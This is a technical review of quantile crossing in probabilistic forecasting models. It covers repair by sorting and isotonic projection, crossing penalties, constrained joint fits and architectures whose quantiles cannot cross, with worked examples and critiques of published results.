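The guarantee holds for each forecast separately, so it also holds for the average over a test set, and no subgroup of patients or days can end up with a higher total loss. When the quantile levels are symmetric around the median, it also holds for the weighted interval score. It assumes nothing about the model, so it applies even to a very bad one. A later section covers how repair behaves when the model is wrong.

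Projection has to use the same scale as the loss, or it can increase the loss. Many models predict on a compressed scale, such as a logarithm, and convert the result back. Suppose the crossed predictions are 100 at the 75% level and 10 at the 90% level. Pooling their logarithms gives 31.6 after conversion, whereas pooling the numbers themselves gives 55. If the outcome is 200, the total loss at the two levels is 246 before repair. It falls to about 239 with the pool at 55 but rises to about 278 with the pool at 31.6. Sorting avoids this problem because a conversion that preserves order gives the same sorted list whether it is applied before or after the sort.

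### Distance to the true quantiles

The other guarantee concerns the true quantiles instead of the outcome. Let $q^*_1\le\dots\le q^*_m$ be the true quantiles, $q_i$ the original predictions and $\tilde q_i$ the repaired ones. For every $p\ge 1$,

$$\Big(\sum_i|\tilde q_i-q^*_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\Big(\sum_i|q_i-q^*_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this inequality compares total absolute errors, and with $p=2$ it compares total squared errors. As $p$ grows, it approaches a comparison of the largest errors. The repaired error is the smaller one, although Fakoor and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved the result for sorting, and the result for projection comes from the older statistical literature on ordered estimates.

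The reason is again that if two true quantiles are in order and their predictions are not, swapping the predictions cannot increase the sum of the errors, each raised to the power $p$. The result for projection then follows from convexity, as before. For squared distance, it is also a special case of a general theorem about projections, which this report later applies to event probabilities.

Suppose the true quantiles on the ward are 10, 16 and 18. The original forecast of 10, 16 and 13 is right at the first two levels and 5 beds too low at the third. Both repairs spread this error over the second and third levels. Sorting leaves errors of 0, 3 and 2 beds, and projection leaves errors of 0, 1.5 and 3.5. The sum of squared errors falls from 25 to 13 with sorting and to 14.5 with projection, but the total absolute error stays at 5 with either repair.

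The guarantee is only that the distance does not grow. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that sorting strictly reduces it for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity if the estimate falls over a stretch of levels where the true curve rises. The true curve must rise there for sorting to help. On a ward where demand is zero on most days, for example, several true quantiles are zero, and sorting their estimates only moves the same errors to different levels. Projection still helps here, because averaging two unequal predictions of the same number reduces the squared error.

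### One level can get worse

Both guarantees apply to the total loss over all levels, but many users need only one level. When demand is 15 beds, sorting raises the loss at the 75% level from 0.25 to 1.5 and lowers the loss at the 90% level from 1.8 to 0.1, so the total falls. A manager who plans with only the 75% quantile doesn't benefit from the lower loss at the 90% level. If the true quantiles are 10, 16 and 18, her forecast was exactly right before sorting and is 3 beds too low afterwards.

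No repair that uses only the predictions can prevent this, because a crossing alone does not show which value is wrong. A manager who knows from past data that the 75% forecasts are much more reliable than the 90% forecasts should keep the 75% value and adjust the 90% value.

The loss guarantee also fails when the levels have unequal weights. If the loss at the 75% level counts double, sorting raises the total loss at an outcome of 15 from 4.8 to 5.6. The terms in the swap argument cancel only if each value carries the same weight in both positions.

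Repair can also change the median, and with it any point prediction that uses the median. Sorting the price forecast of 95, 105 and 100 changes its median from 105 to 100. Repair does not guarantee coverage at any level, and coverage can get worse while the total loss improves, as a later section explains.

### Training through the repair

If every prediction will be repaired, the modeller can include the repair in training. The network produces its original outputs, a final layer sorts or projects them, and training minimizes the pinball loss of the repaired values. Gradient training works because both repairs are differentiable at almost every input. At those inputs, a small enough change to the original outputs leaves their order and the projection's pools unchanged, so sorting only moves the outputs to new positions and projection only averages them within each pool.

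The choice of layer changes what the network learns. In the ward forecast, if the outcome is 15 beds, training without a repair layer pushes the 75% output of 16 down with a force of 0.25 and the 90% output of 13 up with a force of 0.9. With a sorting layer, training treats 13 as the 75% forecast and pushes it up with a force of 0.75, and treats 16 as the 90% forecast and pushes it down with a force of 0.1. Sorting therefore trains each output for the level that matches its current rank instead of a fixed level.

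With a projection layer, both repaired values are 14.5, which is too low. Each original output receives half of the combined upward force of 1.65, so the two rise together and this training case does nothing to uncross them. This is a good reason to combine a repair layer with a crossing penalty, an extra training term that the next section discusses.

The guarantee also doesn't cover training through the repair, because the proofs compare one fixed prediction with its repaired version. A network trained with a sorting layer ends up with different weights, and its sorted forecasts are not guaranteed to be better than the sorted forecasts of a network trained without one.

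Fakoor and colleagues tested both uses of repair on 34 datasets from two public collections. Their ensemble combines the quantiles predicted by six other models, three neural networks and three based on decision trees, with weights that depend on the input. It predicts quantiles at 99 levels, from 1% to 99%. They compared weighted interval scores on held-out cases, averaged over five random splits of each dataset.

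They also introduced a third repair, the min-max sweep, because it runs quickly on the hardware used to train neural networks. It keeps the median fixed and works outwards, replacing each value above the median with the largest so far and each value below it with the smallest so far. In the ward example, it gives 10, 16 and 16. The sweep can increase the total loss, which rises from 1.95 to 2.25 if demand is 11 beds.

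All the methods Fakoor and colleagues tried improved on the ensemble with no penalty and no repair, but only slightly. The best average result came from using the min-max sweep as a training layer, together with a crossing penalty that adapts to the spacing of the levels. The sweep is the only one of the three repairs without a guarantee, so a repair evidently doesn't need a guarantee at prediction time to make a good training layer. The margin was so small that the researchers used an ordinary penalty followed by sorting for most of their other experiments, which seems sensible.

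The swap formula helps to explain the small gains. Neighbouring levels in this experiment are 0.01 apart, so swapping two neighbours that cross by 3 units lowers the summed loss by 0.03, or 0.0003 per level when averaged over the 99 levels. By comparison, a median prediction that is off by one unit has a loss of 0.5. On a dense grid, most crossings are between close neighbours, so repairing them makes the forecast usable but not much more accurate.

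When the repairs were applied only after training, sorting and projection did not worsen the score on any of the 34 datasets, while the min-max sweep worsened it on a few. Sorting and projection are proven never to worsen the score, so their result confirms that the code works. The sweep's result is more informative because it shows that lacking this guarantee matters on real data.

### Repairing stock-price forecasts

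Post-hoc repair is especially attractive for large pretrained forecasters, which a user may be unable to retrain. Yu and colleagues tested it on forecasts of opening, high, low and closing stock prices from eight pretrained models and from a small neural network they trained for each stock.

In these forecasts, the quantiles of each price must be in order, and at each level the high cannot be below the open or the close, nor the low above them. Yu and colleagues first project the four prices at each level onto the nearest valid combination. For example, an open of 100, a high of 99, a low of 98 and a close of 101 become 100, 100, 98 and 100. They then apply isotonic projection to each price across the levels. This keeps the prices in the right order at each level, because a price that is at or below another at every level stays so after both are projected. Solving for both constraints at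 once gave the same average loss.

Repair removed both kinds of violation for every model. The loss in the table is the average pinball loss over levels, prices and days.

| Model | Days with crossed quantiles, before | Days with impossible price combinations, before | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 87.69% | 51.48% | 6.66 | 6.56 |
| TimesFM | 1.07% | 52.66% | 8.37 | 8.33 |
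| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.14% | 62.46% | 8.01 | 7.83 |
| Chronos | 0% | 83.09% | 7.79 | 7.68 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.04% | 46.27% | 7.71 | 7.68 |
| Moirai | 0% | 69.00% | 8.15 | 8.12 |
| Time-MoE | 0% | 76.12% | 8.02 | 7.92 |
| TabPFN | 0% | 63.18% | 6.90 | 6.86 |
| Kronos | 0% | 2.52% | 6.55 | 6.55 |

Most of the pretrained models' improvement did not come from ordering the quantiles. Chronos had no crossed quantiles, yet its loss fell by 0.11, slightly more than that of the small network, whose quantiles crossed on most days, so its gain must come from fixing the price combinations. The same is true of Moirai, Time-MoE and TabPFN. The table therefore doesn't show separately how much ordering the quantiles helped.

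With the small network, Shell, BP and Microsoft had crossed quantiles on 74% to 84% of days but impossible price combinations on 28% or fewer, and their losses fell by roughly half a percent. Meta had both problems every day, and its loss fell by about 5%. This pattern fits a small gain from putting the quantiles in order, although Meta's crossings may also have been larger.

The averages also depend heavily on one company. Yu and colleagues average the losses in each stock's own currency unit, and shares in the London Stock Exchange Group trade at around 7,000 pence. This stock accounts for about two-thirds of both the small network's average loss and the improvement.

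The loss guarantee for the ordering step holds whatever caused the crossing, so it does not depend on estimation noise. Yu and colleagues suggest that the repair works because violations partly reflect such noise, which may be true.

They also compared projection with a version of sorting that reorders the four prices at each level and then the quantiles of each price. Both methods reached a loss of 6.56 on the small network's forecasts, so the choice between them made no practical difference to accuracy here. Sorting changed the forecasts by 1.60 price units on average, against 0.91 for projection, and its largest change was 33.59, against 22.94. This was to be expected, because projection makes the smallest squared change by definition. They argue that the smaller change matters when the user trusts the original model, but a repaired forecast that stays close to the original isn't necessarily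 closer to the truth.

### What pretrained forecasters do by default

Early pretrained forecasters such as Chronos and the original Moirai rarely needed repair, because their quantiles were taken from a full predicted distribution. *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, El Ashhab et al., 2026) compares versions of both with a smaller forecaster that does need repair. The smaller forecaster fits a separate linear quantile regression for each hour of the next day and each quantile level, then applies isotonic regression across the levels.

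Newer models have mostly switched to predicting the quantiles directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of calibration in these models, lists Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt as examples. *Toto 2.0* (2026) calls direct quantile outputs standard among the leading pretrained forecasters and credits them with stability and good calibration. Toto's developers had used a mixture of Student-t distributions, which became numerically unstable as the model grew, and replacing it with direct quantile outputs solved that problem but made quantile crossing possible again.

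Developers deal with it in different ways:

- Toto 2.0 predicts nine quantiles and sorts them whenever it makes a forecast.
- TimesFM 2.5 has a setting for it. Google's example code switches on an option called `fix_quantile_crossing`. Yu and colleagues still found crossings on 3.14% of days, so they presumably ran the model without it.
- The forecaster in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) predicts a starting value and 99 increments, which puts its quantiles in order by construction and makes sorting unnecessary.
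- Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, and trains on their summed pinball loss. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe no step that puts them in order.

Skipping the repair seems to do little harm for Chronos-2, whose quantiles crossed on only 0.04% of the days in the stock-price test. But that test used nine levels between 10% and 90%, and crossings are more likely among the closely spaced or extreme levels that some users need. Chronos-2 also computes any other requested level by interpolating linearly between neighbouring quantiles, so a crossing between two predicted levels affects every level between them.

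Users of such a model can add the missing step in one line of code. Sorting is safer for Chronos-2, which predicts on a compressed scale and then converts its forecasts back to the original units. Sorting gives the same result whether it is done before or after the conversion, while isotonic projection keeps its loss guarantee in the original units only if it is done after the conversion.

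## Penalties and constraints during training

Sorting and projection change a model's quantile forecasts but not its coefficients, so the two no longer match. This is a drawback for an economist who uses the coefficients to learn whether income affects the top of a distribution more than the bottom. Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024), in *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, give this as a reason to fit all the quantile levels together and build the ordering of the quantiles into training.

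### The joint problem

Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010), in *Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation*, minimise the summed pinball loss over all levels, subject to order at every input in a region $D$ that the modeller chooses:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{\tau_k}(y_i,f_k(x_i))\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_k(x)\le f_{k+1}(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in D,\ k<K.$$

If $D$ contains only the $n$ training inputs, this adds $n(K-1)$ constraints. For linear models, Bondell and colleagues need only $K-1$. They rescale every predictor to run from 0 to 1 and let $D$ be the whole box of possible inputs. The gap between two neighbouring quantiles is then $\gamma_0+\gamma_1x_1+\dots+\gamma_px_p$, which is smallest at the corner where every predictor with a negative $\gamma_j$ equals 1 and every other predictor equals 0. So the quantiles are in order throughout the box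 exactly when

$$\gamma_0\ \ge\ \sum_{j=1}^{p}\max(-\gamma_j,0).$$

The shortcut makes the requirement stricter because the fit must change if there is a crossing at any corner of the box. With ten predictors, the box has 1,024 corners, and most of them may be far from any real case.

The choice of region can determine whether the constraint changes the fit. In the earlier example of two lines, $2+0.6x$ at the 10% level and $1+1.4x$ at the 90% level, the gap is $-1+0.8x$. On a region from 3 to 10, the gap is never below 1.4, so the joint fit returns the same two lines as separate fits. On a region from 0 to 10, the gap is −1 at $x=0$, so at least one line has to move. The lines can still cross outside the region, as *Estimation of conditional inequality curves and measures via estimating the conditional quantile* (2024) points out.

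### Penalties for neural networks

A neural network's quantiles are not linear in the inputs, so there is no single worst corner to check, and gradient training has no simple way to enforce thousands of inequalities. Most modellers add a penalty to the loss instead. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Quantile Regression*, train two quantiles on

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\rho_{\tau_1}(y_i,f_1(x_i))+\rho_{\tau_2}(y_i,f_2(x_i))+\lambda\max\{f_1(x_i)-f_2(x_i),\,0\}\Big],\qquad \tau_1<\tau_2.$$

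They prove that the penalty adds no bias if the model family contains the true quantile functions and data are unlimited. The true functions minimise the expected pinball loss and incur no penalty, so they remain the best solution for any $\lambda$.

Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation*, forecast wind power with a squared version that also has a margin $\epsilon$:

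$$c\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\big[\max\{0,\ \epsilon+f_k(x_i)-f_{k+1}(x_i)\}\big]^2.$$

(Their printed formula reverses the two quantiles, which would penalise the correct order.) They used a weight $c$ of 1,000 and a margin of zero.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the pinball loss can rise in exchange for removing a crossing. With the first penalty, a moderate weight can remove the crossing completely. The gradient of the pinball loss with respect to a single prediction never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so if the network could move each prediction freely, any $\lambda$ above 1 would be enough to remove the crossing. Real networks share parameters across cases, so uncrossing one forecast may worsen others, and the necessary weight can be larger.

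The squared penalty behaves differently because its gradient, $2c$ times the violation, shrinks as the crossing gets smaller. With $c=1{,}000$, a pinball-loss gradient of 0.1 balances the penalty while the quantiles still cross by 0.00005. A margin of $\epsilon=0.001$ prevents this, because the same balance then leaves the quantiles 0.00095 apart in the right order. However, a large margin forces some spread where the true quantiles coincide, such as in a ward where demand is usually zero.

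Both penalties test order only at the training inputs, so the quantile curves can still cross elsewhere. If the gap between two curves at a training input is $g$ and neither curve is steeper than $L$, the quantiles stay in order within a distance of $g/(2L)$ from that input. *DP5 without DFT*, which describes a neural network for identifying molecules, sets the margin at one millionth, and a gap that small guarantees order over almost no distance.

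Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks*, give the network the quantile level as an extra input and penalise any decrease in the predicted quantile as the level rises. They draw a random level for each training case, so the penalty is not limited to a fixed list of levels, but it still covers only a sample of inputs and levels.

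Tang and colleagues warn that a larger penalty weight increases bias, so modellers must balance reducing crossing against maintaining accuracy. They compared networks with and without the penalty on three datasets, targeting 80% intervals, and adjusted all the intervals with conformal prediction. Crossing here means that the network's 10% quantile exceeds its 90% quantile before this adjustment.

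| Dataset | Crossing, without → with penalty | Average width, without → with | Coverage, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices ($100,000s) | 0.2% → 0.0% | 2.15 → 3.10 | 80.8% → 79.4% |
| Bike rentals | 0.2% → 0.0% | 84.02 → 89.42 | 82.1% → 81.8% |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.0% → 0.0% | 5.90 → 6.64 | 78.1% → 81.1% |

For house prices, the penalty removed a crossing for one house in 500, but the average interval grew by 44% and the intervals covered slightly fewer sales. Uncrossing so few forecasts seems unlikely to require that much extra width. The aerofoil intervals also widened, by 13%, although neither network produced a crossing on the test data. Differences between training runs, or a badly chosen penalty weight, may account for much of the change. Tang and colleagues propose choosing the weight by the sum of the average interval width and the number of crossings, which ignores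 pinball loss.

In their simulations with 5 to 25 predictors, the penalty did not consistently widen the intervals, which were narrower in three settings and wider in two. Hatalis and colleagues compared their network with other forecasting methods, so their good wind-power scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. In the experiments described earlier, Fakoor and colleagues found a small improvement from penalties and repairs.

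### When the model has the wrong shape

The proof that a penalty adds no bias assumes that the model can represent the true quantiles. In *Simplex Quantile Regression Without Crossing*, Ando and Li (2025) note that research on non-crossing methods has rarely considered what happens when the model cannot.

The earlier example fits straight lines, with unlimited data, to an outcome spread evenly between $-x^2$ and $x^2$ for $x$ from 0 to 1. For this example, the table compares the best separately fitted lines, which cross near $x=0$, with three alternatives that stay in order. By symmetry, the 10% quantile is always the negative of the 90% quantile.

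| Fit | 90% quantile | Average pinball loss | Outcomes at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | $-0.024+0.589x$ | 0.0346 | 90% |
| Separate lines, then sorted | the same, with the sign flipped where the lines cross | 0.0342 | 94% |
| Joint fit, ordered from 0 to 1 | $0.553x$ | 0.0351 | 94% |
| Joint fit, ordered on the whole real line | 0.306 | 0.0504 | 90% |

The true curve, $0.8x^2$, has a loss of 0.0300. Sorting changes the forecast only where the lines cross, while the constraint changes it everywhere, because a straight line cannot move at one end without moving elsewhere. At $x=1$, where the lines did not cross, the 90% line falls from 0.565 to 0.553, further from the true value of 0.8.

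The ranking of the first three fits by loss follows from how they are made. With unlimited data, or on the training data, separate fits have the lowest total pinball loss of any lines in the family, so a constrained fit can at best equal them. Sorting never raises that total, so separate fitting followed by sorting never has a higher loss than a constrained fit. The constraint can still give a lower loss on new cases after training on limited data, so that is where to look for its benefits.

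A binding constraint also distorts coverage. An unconstrained fit can shift its intercept until the right share of outcomes lies below the line, but the constraint can prevent the full shift. Szendrei and colleagues describe this as a bias in the quantile property, and *Non-crossing convex quantile regression* (2022) also warns of it.

In the last row of the table, the modeller requires the lines to stay in order at every $x$. Straight lines that never cross must be parallel, and here symmetry makes both of them flat. The resulting 80% interval has an average coverage of exactly 80%, but it contains every outcome below $x=0.55$ and only 31% of outcomes at $x=1$.

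Joint fitting can also make a correct median wrong, which gives a worse forecast even to someone who uses only the median. A binding constraint pushes the upper line up and the lower line down with equal force, regardless of which one is wrong. Suppose half of all days are quiet, with demand evenly spread between 85 and 115 beds, and the rest are busy, with demand evenly spread between 70 and 130. The median is 100 on both kinds of day, and the 90% quantile is 112 on quiet days and 124 on busy ones. Separate fits would get all four numbers right. Parallel lines must share one slope, but from quiet to busy days the median should stay flat and the 90% quantile should rise by 12 beds. The best joint fit has a rise of 6 beds, which makes all four numbers wrong: the medians become 98 and 104, and the 90% quantiles become 114 and 120.

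### Why constraints can help in small samples

The same pull between levels is useful when data are scarce. Szendrei and colleagues show this by adding a dial, $\alpha$, to the constraint. If each predictor runs from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, their condition for each neighbouring pair is

$$\gamma_0\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\gamma_j|.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the condition requires the lines to be in order only at the average input, which separately fitted lines already satisfy. At $\alpha=1$, it is the constraint of Bondell and colleagues, and as $\alpha$ grows, the lines become parallel. The condition limits how much the slopes can differ between neighbouring levels, much like the fused lasso, a standard method that shrinks such differences towards zero. The better-estimated slopes nearer the median can then help stabilise a noisy slope at the 10% level.

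They tested this on 500 simulated datasets for each setting. The table gives 100 times the error of the estimated 10% quantile when the models fitted five levels. The last column uses the $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation.

| Predictors | Cases | Separate fits | Constraint with $\alpha=1$ | Tuned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 94.5 | 73.4 | 69.4 |
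| 10 | 200 | 47.6 | 40.8 | 34.3 |

The ordinary constraint cut the error by 22% with ten predictors and 50 cases, but by only 1% with four predictors and 200 cases. At the median, the benefit was smaller, with a 9% cut in the hardest of these four settings. This is decent evidence that constraints work as regularisation. With four predictors, most of the improvement came from making the constraint tighter than coherence requires, so the extra shrinkage mattered more than the order.

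With ten predictors and 50 cases, the constraint preserved only 36% of the slopes that truly varied between levels, but it still improved accuracy because the true variation was small compared with the noise. In another design, where some predictors affected only the tails, the tuned version did worse than the ordinary constraint with 200 cases (181.6 against 176.9), though both beat separate fits (199.5). Szendrei and colleagues did not sort the separate fits before comparing them, so sorting alone might have produced part of the improvement.

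### A constrained fit for 70,000 students

Constraints are also easiest to impose on small samples. Chang's school-growth data are far larger. American school systems use student growth percentiles, which rank a pupil's current test score among pupils with similar earlier scores. The calculation needs 100 quantiles for every pupil, so 70,000 pupils produce almost seven million order constraints on about 1,000 coefficients. In the worst case, the running time of the usual linear-programming methods grows with the cube of cases times quantile levels. *Locally sparse estimation for simultaneous functional quantile regression* (2026) still describes finding an efficient algorithm for such constraints as an open challenge.

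Chang uses an augmented Lagrangian, a penalty whose weights adapt to each violation. For pupil $i$ and neighbouring levels $j$ and $j+1$, the violation is $g_{ij}=\max\{0,\ f_j(x_i)-f_{j+1}(x_i)+0.0001\}$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit all the levels without constraints for 100 iterations, using a pinball loss with its kink smoothed out.
2. Minimise the smoothed loss plus $\sum_{i,j}\big(\mu_{ij}\,g_{ij}+\tfrac{c}{2}\,g_{ij}^2\big)$.
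3. Raise each multiplier $\mu_{ij}$ by $c\,g_{ij}$.
4. If the violation has not fallen by at least 10%, multiply $c$ by four.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the largest violation is below one millionth.

The multipliers improve on an ordinary penalty because they increase the penalty only where a crossing persists. On cohorts of more than 70,000 pupils, the method took five to ten minutes and left almost no crossings. Chang reports high agreement with the standard method of separate fits followed by sorting, but gives no figure.

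A simulation measured accuracy against known quantiles, with 3,000 observations, 100 levels and 20 replications. The constrained method had an average error of 3.56 score points, compared with 1.12 for separate fits followed by sorting. Across the replications, the error ranged from 3.23 to 3.92 for the constrained method and from 0.81 to 1.40 for the sorted fits. Chang calls the difference of 2.44 points a "validity tax", meaning the accuracy lost in exchange for quantiles that form a possible distribution.

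The comparison does not support that reading. The sorted fits are also in order, so both methods produce coherent quantiles, but the sorted fits have less than a third of the error. The constraint does not rule out the right answer either, because the true neighbouring quantiles in the simulation are at least 0.25 points apart, 2,500 times the margin that Chang requires. Since the true quantiles satisfy the constraint so easily, imposing it should not triple the error.

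The optimiser is a more likely cause, because it stops once the quantiles are in order, even if the pinball loss is still falling. Smoothing the loss probably matters less. On the original score scale, Chang's smoothing setting would shift a quantile by about 0.025 points at most, although the shift could reach roughly 1.5 points at the extreme levels if the scores were standardised first. Running the same code without the constraints would separate these effects from any harm the constraints do, but Chang reports no such run.

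A difference of 2.44 points is not negligible for growth percentiles, although Chang considers it negligible next to the measurement error of a standardised test (about 10 to 15 points). With the simulation's typical spread of 12.5 points, an error of 3.56 at the median would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 39th or 61st, while an error of 1.12 would move the pupil to the 46th or 54th.

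Chang also objects that sorted quantiles no longer minimise the original loss. That is true, but sorting either lowers the total loss on the training data or leaves it unchanged. With 70,000 pupils, there is also little sampling noise for a constraint to reduce, so fitting the quantiles separately and then sorting them looks like the better choice for this task, unless someone needs to interpret the coefficients.

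## Networks whose quantiles cannot cross

A penalty reduces crossings at the training inputs but doesn't rule them out at new inputs. To guarantee ordered quantiles without repairing each prediction, a modeller can use a network whose formula keeps them in order for any weights and any input. Such a network can be trained on ordinary pinball loss, without enforcing a constraint or choosing a penalty weight.

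### A base quantile and positive gaps

The simplest of these designs predicts one quantile and the gaps above it. For $K$ levels, the network outputs a base $h(x)$ and $K-1$ raw increments $s_j(x)$, which may have either sign. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^s)$, turns each increment into a positive gap, and the quantiles are running totals:

$$\hat q_1(x)=h(x),\qquad \hat q_k(x)=h(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\big(1+e^{s_j(x)}\big).$$

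Softplus leaves large positive increments almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. If the raw increment between the 75% and 90% quantiles is −3, the gap between them is $\log(1+e^{-3})\approx 0.049$. The outcome has a forecast probability of 15% of landing in that gap, so the implied density there is $0.15/0.049\approx 3.1$ per unit. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, the same two quantiles are 0.61 apart and the density between them averages about 0.25, so the network's forecast has a spike about twelve times as high.

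If the pinball loss would be lower with the two quantiles reversed, training keeps pushing the raw increment down. A raw increment of −10 gives a gap of 0.00005 between the quantiles. The loss would still be lower if they crossed, but this now shows up as a near-zero gap, which passes every coherence check. A later section considers what one can infer from such a gap.

A collapsed gap is also slow to reopen. The slope of softplus at −3 is 0.047, so a training signal to widen the gap reaches the raw increment at about a twentieth of its strength. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative increment gives a gap of zero and a slope of zero. Shen and colleagues warn that ReLU can produce unreasonable zero gaps. Their non-crossing quantile network uses a function that equals $s+1$ for positive increments and $e^s$ for negative ones, which behaves much like softplus.

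Their network also uses a different anchor, the average of the $K$ quantiles. It predicts this average and the gaps between neighboring quantiles, then places the lowest quantile so that the quantiles have the predicted average. With an average of 10 beds and gaps of 1 and 4, the quantiles are 8, 9 and 13. When the lowest quantile is the anchor, every other quantile depends on an estimate from the tail, where observations are scarce.

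Either version guarantees order at the $K$ trained levels for every input, even one far outside the training data. It can represent any strictly increasing list of quantiles, and training it takes little more computation than training an ordinary network with $K$ outputs. However, it cannot represent exact ties. A ward with no demand on most days has several quantiles at zero, which would require raw increments of minus infinity. Huang and colleagues accordingly assume that neighbouring true quantiles stay a fixed distance apart when they prove convergence rates for their softplus network.

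Drawing straight lines between the predicted quantiles preserves their order at the levels in between. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds this interpolation into the network, so that it can return quantiles at any levels between 0 and 1 and keep them in order.

### The quantile level as an input

Another kind of network takes the level $\tau$ as an extra input and returns a single quantile. Its quantiles cannot cross if its output never falls as $\tau$ rises. This holds if every weight on a path from $\tau$ to the output is non-negative and every activation function is non-decreasing. Raising $\tau$ then cannot lower any unit in the first layer, so it cannot lower any unit in the second, and so on to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a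 paper on the behaviour of materials, gives this proof and obtains non-negative weights by squaring unrestricted parameters.

In 2017, Cannon, in *Non-crossing nonlinear regression quantiles by monotone composite quantile regression neural network*, applied the idea to rainfall extremes, with exponentials in place of squares:

$$z_1=\phi\big(e^{a}\tau+Wx+b_1\big),\qquad z_{l+1}=\phi\big(e^{V_l}z_l+b_{l+1}\big).$$

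Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and the exponential applies to each weight separately. The weights $W$ on the ordinary inputs are unconstrained, so predicted rainfall can rise or fall with temperature.

The choice of activation function limits the distributions such a network can represent. ReLU bends only upwards, and adding or composing upward-bending functions with positive weights gives another upward-bending function. The quantile function then gets steeper as the level rises, so the density can only fall from the lowest outcome to the highest. That suits many waiting times but rules out a bell curve, whose quantile function flattens towards the median before it steepens again. S-shaped activations avoid this problem because they bend both ways. The min-max network also avoids it, by combining the maxima and minima of rising linear functions. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities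 with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) compares this network with other monotone designs on quantile regression.

Wang, Shin and Bai (2023), in *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty*, note that networks with only non-negative weights may need longer training or many more neurons. Their partial monotonic network restricts fewer weights. It processes the level and the ordinary inputs in separate subnetworks, adds the results and passes them through a final layer:

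$$G(x,\tau)=f\big(g_c(\tau)+g_{uc}(x)\big).$$

Only $g_c$ and $f$ need non-negative weights. The final layer has to be nonlinear, because with a linear one the quantile level would have the same effect at every input, and all the forecasts would have the same spread. Wang and colleagues name ReLU as their activation function. Used as described, it would restrict the network to decreasing densities, but the fitted densities they show closely match a bell curve, so their code presumably does something the description omits.

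These networks guarantee that quantiles stay in order at every level, including levels not used in training, but they need a separate pass for each quantile. Cannon's method also trains on one copy of the data per level, so 19 levels require 19 times as many rows. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (Decke, Jenß and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed for one forecast at $T$ levels from a network with $H$ hidden layers of width $L$. It grows as $THL^2$ for Cannon's design and as $HL^2+LT+T\log T$ for a network that outputs all the quantiles at once and sorts them. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for training by drawing random levels for each batch of cases.

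Order does not stop the spread from collapsing. A large network can memorise its training data by predicting the observed outcome at every level. Its pinball loss is then zero, and its quantiles never cross because they are all equal. Wang and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind after training on 2,000 simulated cases with 20 predictors: a network with three layers of 1,000 neurons predicted a narrow spike where the true distribution was a bell curve. They counter it with a term that penalises quantiles at two random levels for being close together:

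$$-\lambda\log\big(|G(x,\tau)-G(x,\tau')|+1/\alpha\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, chosen on held-out data, the forecasts matched the true spread closely. With $\lambda=2.5$ they were too wide.

### Spline quantile functions

A network can also output the parameters of a whole quantile function in one pass. Gasthaus and colleagues proposed this in 2019 with a function made of straight segments, and Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, use a version of it. If the segments meet at levels $0=d_0<d_1<\dots<d_L=1$, such a function has the form

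$$Q(\tau)=\gamma+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l\,\min\{\max(\tau-d_{l-1},0),\ d_l-d_{l-1}\},\qquad m_l\ge 0.$$

The network predicts the starting value $\gamma$ and the slopes $m_l$. Each term adds a segment's slope times the length of the segment below $\tau$, so the function never decreases as $\tau$ rises and the quantiles stay in order at every level.

Within a segment the density is $1/m_l$, so the forecast is a histogram. With enough segments it can approximate almost any shape, but its range is finite, which matters to someone who needs the 99.9% quantile of a flood. *TabICLv2* (2026), a pretrained model for tables of data, adds exponential tails beyond its outermost predicted levels. Above the highest predicted level $\alpha_R$, its quantile function has slope $\beta_R/(1-\tau)$, which integrates to

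$$Q(\tau)=Q(\alpha_R)+\beta_R\log\frac{1-\alpha_R}{1-\tau}.$$

If the highest predicted quantile were the 90% quantile, at 118 beds, and $\beta_R$ were 5, the 99% quantile would be $118+5\log 10\approx 129.5$. The middle part of this model also consists of straight segments, but a correction after prediction, rather than the architecture, keeps its quantiles in order.

Van Belle and colleagues train their spline on an approximation to the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Evaluating the spline at more levels takes little extra computation, because the network runs only once per forecast. Because they have the whole function, they can also penalise changes between successive forecasts for the same day, with extra weight on the part of the distribution a planner uses. In tests on two datasets, the penalty made forecasts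 more stable without a substantial loss in quality.

### Lattices

A lattice is a lookup table that interpolates between its entries. Suppose it has two inputs between 0 and 1, the level $\tau$ and a measure $u$ of how busy the day is, with one entry for each corner of the square:

$$f(u,\tau)=(1-u)\big[(1-\tau)\theta_{00}+\tau\theta_{01}\big]+u\big[(1-\tau)\theta_{10}+\tau\theta_{11}\big].$$

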